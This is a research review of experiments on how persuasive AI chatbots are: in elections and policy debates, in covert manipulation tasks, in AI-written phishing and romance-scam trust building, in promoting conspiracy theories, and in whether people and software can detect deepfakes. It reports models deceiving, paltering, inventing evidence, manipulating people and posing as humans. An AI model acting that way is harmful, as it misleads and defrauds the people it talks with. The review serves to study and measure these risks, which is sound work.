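The *Science* team also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models had made, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did.

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to give facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 percentage points, while imitation training, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 5.

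Persuasion and inaccuracy probably rose together because the models made more claims. When told to give facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that has to produce that many facts probably runs out of well-established ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since telling one model to make information up raised its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

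Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with a trial average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore read nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

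People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccuracy evidently did the persuader little harm. Accuracy also varied a lot between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so.

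### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* paper, tested chatbot persuasion about real elections. In the main US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and named a policy or personal quality that mattered to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported one of the two candidates. They knew in advance that it was an AI and that it would try to persuade them.

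According to the published peer reviews, the average shift was about 3 points, of which 34 per cent, or roughly one point, remained after 41 days. The pattern repeated in Canada and Poland, with effects of different sizes. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters across the *Nature* and *Science* papers often moved by 10 points or more.

Effects were also much larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among 501 residents, support moved by about 10 to 23 points depending on the group. Most people had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump and heard fewer arguments on either side. The groups were small, though, and one analysis of strong opponents included only 99 people.

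The models made more false or misleading claims when arguing for Trump than for Harris, although they were instructed to stick to facts. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai reviewed the paper for *Nature* and wrote a commentary on it, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and so spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the models are instructed to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

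The reviewers mainly objected to the explanation of why the chatbots worked. Lin and colleagues had rated the conversations for 27 strategies and found that politeness and factual argument were correlated with larger shifts. One reviewer replied that this evidence is only correlational, since the researchers hadn't randomly assigned the strategies. People who are already open to persuasion may ask sincere questions and get polite, factual answers, so their openness could explain both the strategy and the shift. Vargiu and Nai added that the prompts had told the models to be respectful and factual, so the models' use of these strategies mainly showed that they follow instructions.

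Another complaint was that the supplement contained more than 40 analyses with no correction for their number. Even if there were no real effects, 40 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about two false positives. The main effect is unlikely to be a false positive, but some of the differences between subgroups could be.

The *Nature* study also tested the role of facts experimentally, by forbidding some models to use them. This is better evidence than the ratings, but later critics pointed out that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation generally, so a drop in persuasion doesn't necessarily mean that the facts had persuaded people.

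### Seven models against campaign advertisements

Those critics, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), asked in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* whether chatbots could persuade people more effectively than existing campaign methods. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they tested seven models on two US policy questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that state residents pay.

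Their main measure was the share of people who took the persuader's side afterwards, so their percentages aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale. On immigration, a real 30- to 60-second advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the gains were 13.6 points for the chatbots and about 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement's page blank, so the team borrowed a figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

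The comparison also involved unequal doses. The median conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words and the participant 68, so the participant got much more argument than someone who watches a half-minute video. This may not matter to a campaign, which would want to know which method works better in the form people would encounter it. But an advertisement can reach viewers who never agreed to a political conversation.

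Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, with GPT and Gemini models in between. In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7. The margin of error on each was about 3 points, so the difference between these two models is probably real, but the order of the models between them is uncertain. Nearly every model complied with its instructions to persuade, though Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead.

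Chen and colleagues contradicted the *Science* paper on the effect of instructions. In their first experiment, they used the same fact-giving prompt and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. In the second, the prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. So the 2.3-point gain in the table above probably depended on the models of early 2025. Newer models may already choose a good strategy by themselves, in which case a fixed instruction can make them less persuasive.

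Chen and colleagues also rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest shifts, while citing sources and numbers was not associated with any. They acknowledge that this analysis has the same weakness as the ratings in *Nature*, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a politician to someone it has already persuaded.

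### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Earlier studies comparing language models with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that much of the disagreement between studies came from differences in context. Some of those studies also favoured the model because the human persuaders had no reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more when participants chose the answer they argued for. Participants chose the persuader's answer on 67.5 per cent of questions when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 per cent when it was a person.

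The difference was larger when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, which 45.7 per cent of quiz takers chose when Claude argued for it and 35.4 per cent chose when a human did. Some people would have chosen the wrong answer without persuasion, so only the gap of about 10 percentage points shows Claude's advantage. Claude's influence declined during the quiz while the humans' did not, and quiz takers may have learned not to trust it. Unlike quiz questions, most political questions don't have answers that people can check.

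The strongest comparison comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who tested people with proven skill in persuasion on ten UK policy questions between October 2025 and May 2026. They found some of these people through a four-round tournament with 1,154 contestants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

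| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but their improvement wasn't statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

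Speed explains most of the difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from saying more in the same conversation, rather than from having better arguments or understanding people better than a champion debater does.

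This also limits how far the result generalises. The humans had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start writing while they waited for a reply. The AI would lose much of this advantage in speech, because listeners can only take in so many words a minute. The human persuaders were also all strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than the AI.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

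Most of these trials measured people's stated opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, for example on nuclear disarmament or the voting system. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

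The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A trial that measures only opinions would therefore miss the chatbot's success in mobilising existing supporters.

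Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that chatbots' effects on opinions and on behaviour are uncorrelated, a stronger claim than their data support. Their first experiment compared 15 chatbot versions and found a correlation of 0.05, but with so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment compared only eight, so the range is even wider. The results do show that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is a poor guide to their effect on behaviour.

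The results for donations were similar to those for petitions. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. The AI increased giving by about 21p per person and the canvassers by about 7p. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving.

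### Paid participants and absent opponents

All of these participants had signed up to take surveys for money. People who volunteer for a ten-minute conversation with a stranger or a chatbot may be easier to persuade than those who would decline. Weighting the *Science* sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education made little difference to the results, but such weighting can't correct for willingness to take part.

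Payment also bought participants' attention, though perhaps less of it than critics assume. Participants in the *Science* trial would have received the same fee for leaving after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average, so the money better explains why they started the conversation than why they continued. A campaign would still have to find millions of people willing to start one, which all three Hackenburg teams name as a major obstacle to using such chatbots at scale.

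Participants might also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. If so, the effect should vanish once they forget the conversation. In the *Science* trial, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An effect that kept losing 60 per cent a month would be less than a thousandth of its original size after ten months, so the fading seems to slow down, and a small part of the change looks real and lasting. But the margin of error is wide, and the AI's remaining effect could be as low as 0.4 points.

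The absence of an opponent is harder to correct for. Each participant heard only one side, and nobody contradicted the chatbot. If two campaigns had equally good chatbots and both reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out, and the advantage would go to whichever side reached more people. The US election experiment is a partial exception, because it ran from August to early November 2024, when participants could hardly avoid the real campaigns. About a third of the effect persisted despite this exposure, although no one was specifically rebutting the chatbot's claims.

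*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued with people who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. It persuaded them less when they had first received a message portraying it as politically biased. In a real campaign, each side would have reason to send such messages about the other's chatbot.

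## Experiments that separate manipulation from honest persuasion

The political trials counted any change in opinion as persuasion, whether a sound argument or an invented statistic caused it. To study manipulation separately, researchers need a definition they can apply to a conversation. It also helps to measure outcomes closer to real harm than a change in opinion, such as clicking a fraudulent link or forming a false belief.

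### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's decision-making. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate without deceiving, for instance by exploiting someone's guilt. Coercion isn't persuasion, because it uses force or threats that the person can't realistically resist. The boundary is blurry, and El-Sayed and colleagues count milder threats, such as a chatbot's threat to end the conversation, as manipulation.

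They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person comes to believe or do, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, someone might use good arguments to persuade you to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. Process harm is harm to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and on this account manipulation always involves it, even when the result is good. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising may improve the client's health but still have wronged them.

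It is less clear that a failed attempt harms anyone, since a person who notices a guilt trip and ignores it doesn't seem to have lost any autonomy. The concept of process harm is useful in practice because testers can look for it in a model's replies before release, before anyone has suffered consequences.

A true but selective message is hard to classify under the definition. Suppose a sleeping tablet sends 90 per cent of users to sleep within 20 minutes but leaves 30 per cent groggy the next morning, and a chatbot mentions only the first fact. The chatbot has supplied a relevant fact, as rational persuasion requires, but has also made the person's decision worse. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking as a mechanism with an intermediate risk of harm. They say arranging information is manipulative when it exploits biases to hide or distract from what matters most.

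On that reading, whether the omission is manipulative depends on what the listener expects. Someone who thinks the chatbot is giving neutral advice will probably take the omission to mean that there are no side effects, while someone who knows it is arguing one side, as a lawyer does, can allow for that. The same sentence could therefore be manipulative in one conversation and acceptable in another, which is a problem for any test that scores only the text.

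### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues used this definition in the most extensive experiments on manipulation so far. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. As in the political trials, participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

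The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. In the first, participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to manipulate. In the second, the model had the covert goal but was told not to deceive. In the third, participants read six information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how manipulation compares with balanced information.

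Afterwards, participants could make two commitments, one in principle and one that cost them money.

| Subject | The choice | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
| Finance | Split an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
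| Health | Prefer one of two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers told participants at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, among people who started out neutral or already leaning the model's way, 316 of those who talked with the manipulative model moved at least half of the remaining distance towards its side and 328 did not, giving odds of 0.96. Among people who read the cards, 99 moved that far and 489 did not, giving odds of 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives an odds ratio of about 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation made no difference. The shares who moved that far were 49 per cent and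 17 per cent, so the outcome was about 2.9 times as likely with the manipulative model, not 4.76 times.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal. Both are relative to the cards. A "flipped" view is one that crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
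|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped view | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In policy, both versions of the model had statistically significant effects on every measure except donations. In finance, both had significant effects on every measure except requests for an adviser. In health, only two of the eight comparisons were significant, and one of those was a negative effect, with the goal-only model strengthening fewer people's views than the cards did.

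King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary, says that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the cards were much more persuasive on some subjects than others. They strengthened the views of 58 per cent of the relevant participants in health, 47 per cent in policy and only 17 per cent in finance. With the manipulative model, the figures were 59, 56 and 49 per cent. On this measure, finance has the largest odds ratio mainly because its cards, which imitated analysts' opinions, persuaded so few people. The health cards imitated user reviews, which participants may have found more convincing. The model's built-in caution about health may also have made it duller, as participants rated it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

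It's also unclear how much of the effect in finance was manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards did, in which case some of the effect was closer to teaching. The manipulative model did influence decisions about real money, as 62 per cent of the people who talked to it staked their bonus, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. But the experiment doesn't show that staking the bonus was a bad decision. The staked money could double, stay the same or halve, and if those results were equally likely, the average stake would have grown by about 17 per cent.

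Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, fewer participants in India strengthened their views, but more made commitments. These comparisons pool people who talked with the AI and people who read cards, so they may partly reflect national differences in how people respond to surveys and bonuses. They are still a good reason not to assume that results from the UK or the US apply elsewhere.

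### Why frequent manipulation did not predict success

For the policy conversations only, Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning a group of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal.

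The first version used cues more than three times as often as the second, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. In finance, however, the instructions meant that more people's views grew stronger, and in health they increased both strengthened and flipped views. More manipulation therefore sometimes goes with more success, but the number of cues predicts success poorly.

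One likely reason is that some cues backfire. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them when the model maligned a group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them. No cue had a significant association with commitments. These are only correlations, and the model could have turned to fear and guilt because someone was already resisting.

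Another reason is that most replies, even from the model instructed to manipulate, contained no cue. Both versions mainly argued, and the arguments may have produced most of the effect, as they seem to have in the political trials. The list of cues also leaves out cherry-picking, so a goal-only model that selected facts one-sidedly would have looked honest.

The counts are also rough, because the language model that made them was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Such errors tend to make real relationships between cues and outcomes harder to detect.

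By contrast, a smaller experiment found that more intense manipulation had larger effects. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks with neutral or manipulative AI responses. On an index from 0 to 1, appeals to authority scored 0.58 and neutral responses 0.22. But the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reaction, so a frightening message could score highly without changing anyone's decision. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. The experiment is weak evidence against the much larger Google DeepMind studies, though manipulation might work better in a single message than in a conversation where people can push back.

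### Phishing emails to volunteers

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over information. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to the recipient, is convenient to study because researchers can count clicks on a harmless link.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, to four groups that were sent different kinds of email. For one group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them an email. In that group 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for an email written by human experts. The click rate was 56 per cent for AI emails written with some human help and 12 per cent for ordinary spam.

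With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between the AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI personalised each email. The result shows that cheap automation could already get strangers to click in 2024, with models that are now long out of date, but it doesn't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts would have with the same information. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field of work, which made the AI's search easier, and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made the emails less surprising.

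AI-written phishing emails were much less successful in a later study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), which sent 268 of them to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, equal to 11 per cent of the volunteers or 4.5 per cent of the emails. The emails didn't draw on research into each recipient, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, but the participants were also very different. No comparison group received human-written emails, so the study can't show whether AI made these older people any more vulnerable. Heiding and Lermen call everyone who clicked "compromised", but clicking is only the first step towards losing money or a password.

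Surveys measure harm less directly than clicks do. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, and more personalised emails as less suspicious still. People may behave differently when they have a full inbox and no researcher is asking them to look for signs of fraud. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rightly treats such judgements and clicks as separate measures. It also cites a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues with around 7,700 recipients, which shows that larger tests of clicks are feasible.

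### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks or months building affection and trust by text before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could build that trust. Each of 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days and believed that both were human. One was a human operator and the other an AI agent that imitated human texting habits.

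Participants trusted the AI significantly more. They also complied with 46 per cent of its requests, compared with 18 per cent of the human's. If each participant received one request from each partner, about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human, so much of the gap could be due to chance. The gap also depends on the skill of the human operators, who lacked a professional scammer's detailed playbooks and months of practice.

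The experiment stopped before the stage at which scammers ask for large sums, but it covered the kind of work that takes up most of a scam company's labour. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, while senior staff extracted the money.

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the AI manipulated people throughout because it misrepresented what it was. Yet most of its messages could have been harmless in themselves, since asking about someone's day is normal between friends. Counting fearful or guilt-inducing replies would probably miss almost all manipulation of this kind.

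### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, which raised the hope that arguing for the truth gives an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

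| Model | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | (same experiment) | +16.1 | −25.3 |
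| Grok 4 | (same experiment) | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation about the theory, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups. The prompts allowed the models to invent evidence unless the instructions demanded accuracy. When they could invent evidence, truth gave no consistent advantage on average. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial.

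The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This was a difference in propensity, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have been less persuasive if it had complied.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half, partly because the model stopped promoting the theory in 15 per cent of conversations. When it did try, it still had about 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It did this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for instance by stressing a suspicious fact and leaving out the innocent explanation. The last experiment also suggests that lying isn't the main source of persuasive power. Fact-checking classed 41 per cent of Claude's supporting claims as false,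 against 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini, but Claude shifted people's views at least as much as either.

In the political trials, permission to invent facts did not make a model more persuasive, but in this experiment, banning falsehoods clearly made the model less persuasive. The topics may explain the difference, since many true facts support either side of a tax debate but few support a false conspiracy theory.

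Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for a theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody published these posts.

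Corrections also worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the AI's false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the whole transcript, and someone misled by a real propagandist would be unlikely to get one like it.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

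All of these models had instructions to influence people. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tested what models do without such instructions by simulating 6,000 conversations between five chatbots and users played by language models. The conversations started from questions on Reddit, and the simulated users had 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, some chatbots had instructions to persuade, but the main results come from those without.

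All but three of 7,657 replies from these chatbots contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human answers to the same questions. Almost any helpful answer that gives reasons would count, because the list includes appeals to logic. These were the most common technique, appearing in 69 per cent of the chatbots' replies. The list also includes encouragement, which was especially common in conversations about mental health. Human answers relied more on negative emotions and personal anecdotes, and only humans used threats. The audit mostly found rational persuasion and ordinary kindness, so it isn't evidence that chatbots manipulate people in nearly every reply.

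Akbulut and colleagues give a better figure for unprompted manipulation. In simulated conversations where Gemini 3 Pro was told only to help the user reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative cue. At a rate this low, many of the detected cues could be mistakes by the language model that counted them.

Even the 1.9 per cent figure may not apply to real users. With simulated users, the model used cues in 64.5 per cent of replies when instructed to manipulate and 22.3 per cent when given only a goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones. If simulation inflated the 1.9 per cent figure by a similar factor, the real rate would be below 1 per cent.

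Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations and test instructions that would be unethical to use on real people. But a simulated user has no money to lose or loneliness to exploit. When it writes that it has changed its mind, this shows only what another language model predicts a person would write.

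## Experiments on whether people and software can spot synthetic content

In a basic detection experiment, researchers mix real and synthetic items, show them to people or run them through detection software, and count the right answers. Software beats people in some studies, people beat software in others, and sometimes neither does much better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from differences between the fakes, so knowing how generators work helps explain it.

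### From noise to a picture

Many current image and video generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. To train one, developers take a real picture and mix in random noise, like the static on an old television:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture ranges from almost pure noise when a is near 0 to almost clean when a is near 1. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. The developers added the noise, so they know the right answer and can adjust the network to reduce its error. They repeat this over a huge number of captioned pictures.

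To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static and the user's description. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the process repeats on the slightly cleaner result, typically for a few dozen rounds. Removing all the noise at once would work badly, because pure static is consistent with almost any picture and the network's best single estimate would be a blurry average. With small steps, the early rounds settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. Developers can also "distil" a generator by training a second one to do the same work in only a few rounds.

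A video generator works on all the frames of a short clip together, which helps keep a face the same across frames. In text-to-video mode, it works only from a description, while in image-to-video mode it also gets a picture to use as the first frame, so it mainly has to generate the movement.

Many detection experiments used fakes made with two older methods. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, where one produces fakes and the other learns to distinguish them from real items. A face swap replaces the face in a real video and leaves the body and background unchanged.

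Voice cloning relies on conditioning, or giving a network extra information that steers its output. In a common design, one network turns a short recording of a person into a list of numbers that captures qualities such as pitch and accent. A second network uses those numbers and a written text to produce a map of how loud each frequency should be at each moment. A third turns the map into sound. Because the system is already trained on many speakers, it needs only a short sample to imitate a new one, even if that person has never said any of the words in the text.

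### Why detectors fail on new generators

Most detectors are neural networks trained on real and fake items. A detector learns whatever separates the two groups. With GAN faces, this may be a faint regular pattern that the generator leaves when it enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full-size picture. With face swaps, it may be a seam around the face, or a face slightly sharper than its surroundings.

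A detector trained on older fakes may miss newer ones, because a fully generated clip has no seam between edited and original footage, and a generator with a different design leaves different patterns. The detector may also have learned an incidental difference between the real and fake videos in its training set. If the fakes were more heavily compressed, for example, it may flag any compressed video as fake. Watermarks and provenance records (signed data that states how a file was made) are added deliberately, but generators leave these other traces by accident, and the next generator may not leave them.

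### Experiments with older generators

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people on images, sound and video from tools publicly available at the time. They asked participants to go at their normal speed for browsing social media. Overall accuracy was 51.2 per cent, ranging from 49.4 per cent for images to 54.5 per cent for video with sound. People who said they knew a lot about deepfakes did no better than people who had never heard of them, and older participants did worse than younger ones.

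Participants tended to call items real, which the average does not show. They judged 64.6 per cent of authentic items correctly but only 38.8 per cent of synthetic ones. They therefore called synthetic items fake about 3 percentage points more often than authentic ones (38.8 against 35.4 per cent). That difference measures their ability better than either accuracy figure alone, because someone who called everything fake would catch every fake without any skill. The results for video with sound are harder to interpret because participants had to say whether the picture, the sound, both or neither was synthetic. If only the exact answer counted, random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, not 50.

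In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida compared how well people and software detect synthetic content. In the first of two studies, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them real and half made by StyleGAN2, a GAN from Nvidia. The researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws. The students labelled 31 per cent of the fake faces and 33 per cent of the real ones as fake, so they were essentially unable to tell them apart. The better of two software detectors was 97 per cent accurate.

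In the second study, people did better than the software, reversing the earlier result. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos, half of them face manipulations from a public dataset released in 2020. They labelled 50 per cent of the fakes and 25 per cent of the real videos as fake, for an accuracy of 63 per cent. The better detector was 49 per cent accurate. It caught 83 per cent of the fakes, but only because it labelled most videos as fake, including 86 per cent of the real ones.

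Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that machines are better at images and people at video, but the experiment can't clearly separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the choice of detectors. For the faces, they picked detectors already known to work on images from GANs. For the videos, they avoided detectors trained on the dataset the videos came from, which made the test harder but a fair measure of how well detectors cope with unfamiliar material. The 97 per cent figure shows how well a detector can do when its training suits the generator, but it is little evidence of how well detectors would do on images from diffusion models.

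### Face swaps in home videos

In early 2025 a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces into a video that he sent them, and detection software failed to recognise the results as fake. The camera moved a lot in the video, and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden. These conditions are normal in amateur video but rare in the datasets that researchers use to test detectors.

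For *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) built a collection of videos called CharadesDF. They paid 100 people to film themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug, and made a face-swapped version of each of the 500 videos with a free program that requires no coding. Another 100 people each judged 60 videos as real or fake and were right 78.4 per cent of the time, while the 95 software detectors averaged 53.7 per cent.

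On DF40, an existing collection of clearer YouTube footage, people scored 74.3 per cent and the 95 detectors averaged 61.0 per cent. Anyone who needed a detector would choose a better one than average, but on the CharadesDF home videos there was hardly a good one to choose, since the scores clustered tightly around 50 per cent. One detector design, Capsule, was 88.4 per cent accurate on DF40 after training on other DF40 videos, but only 56.2 per cent after training on an older dataset. Even the DF40-trained version was only 55.3 per cent accurate on the home videos.

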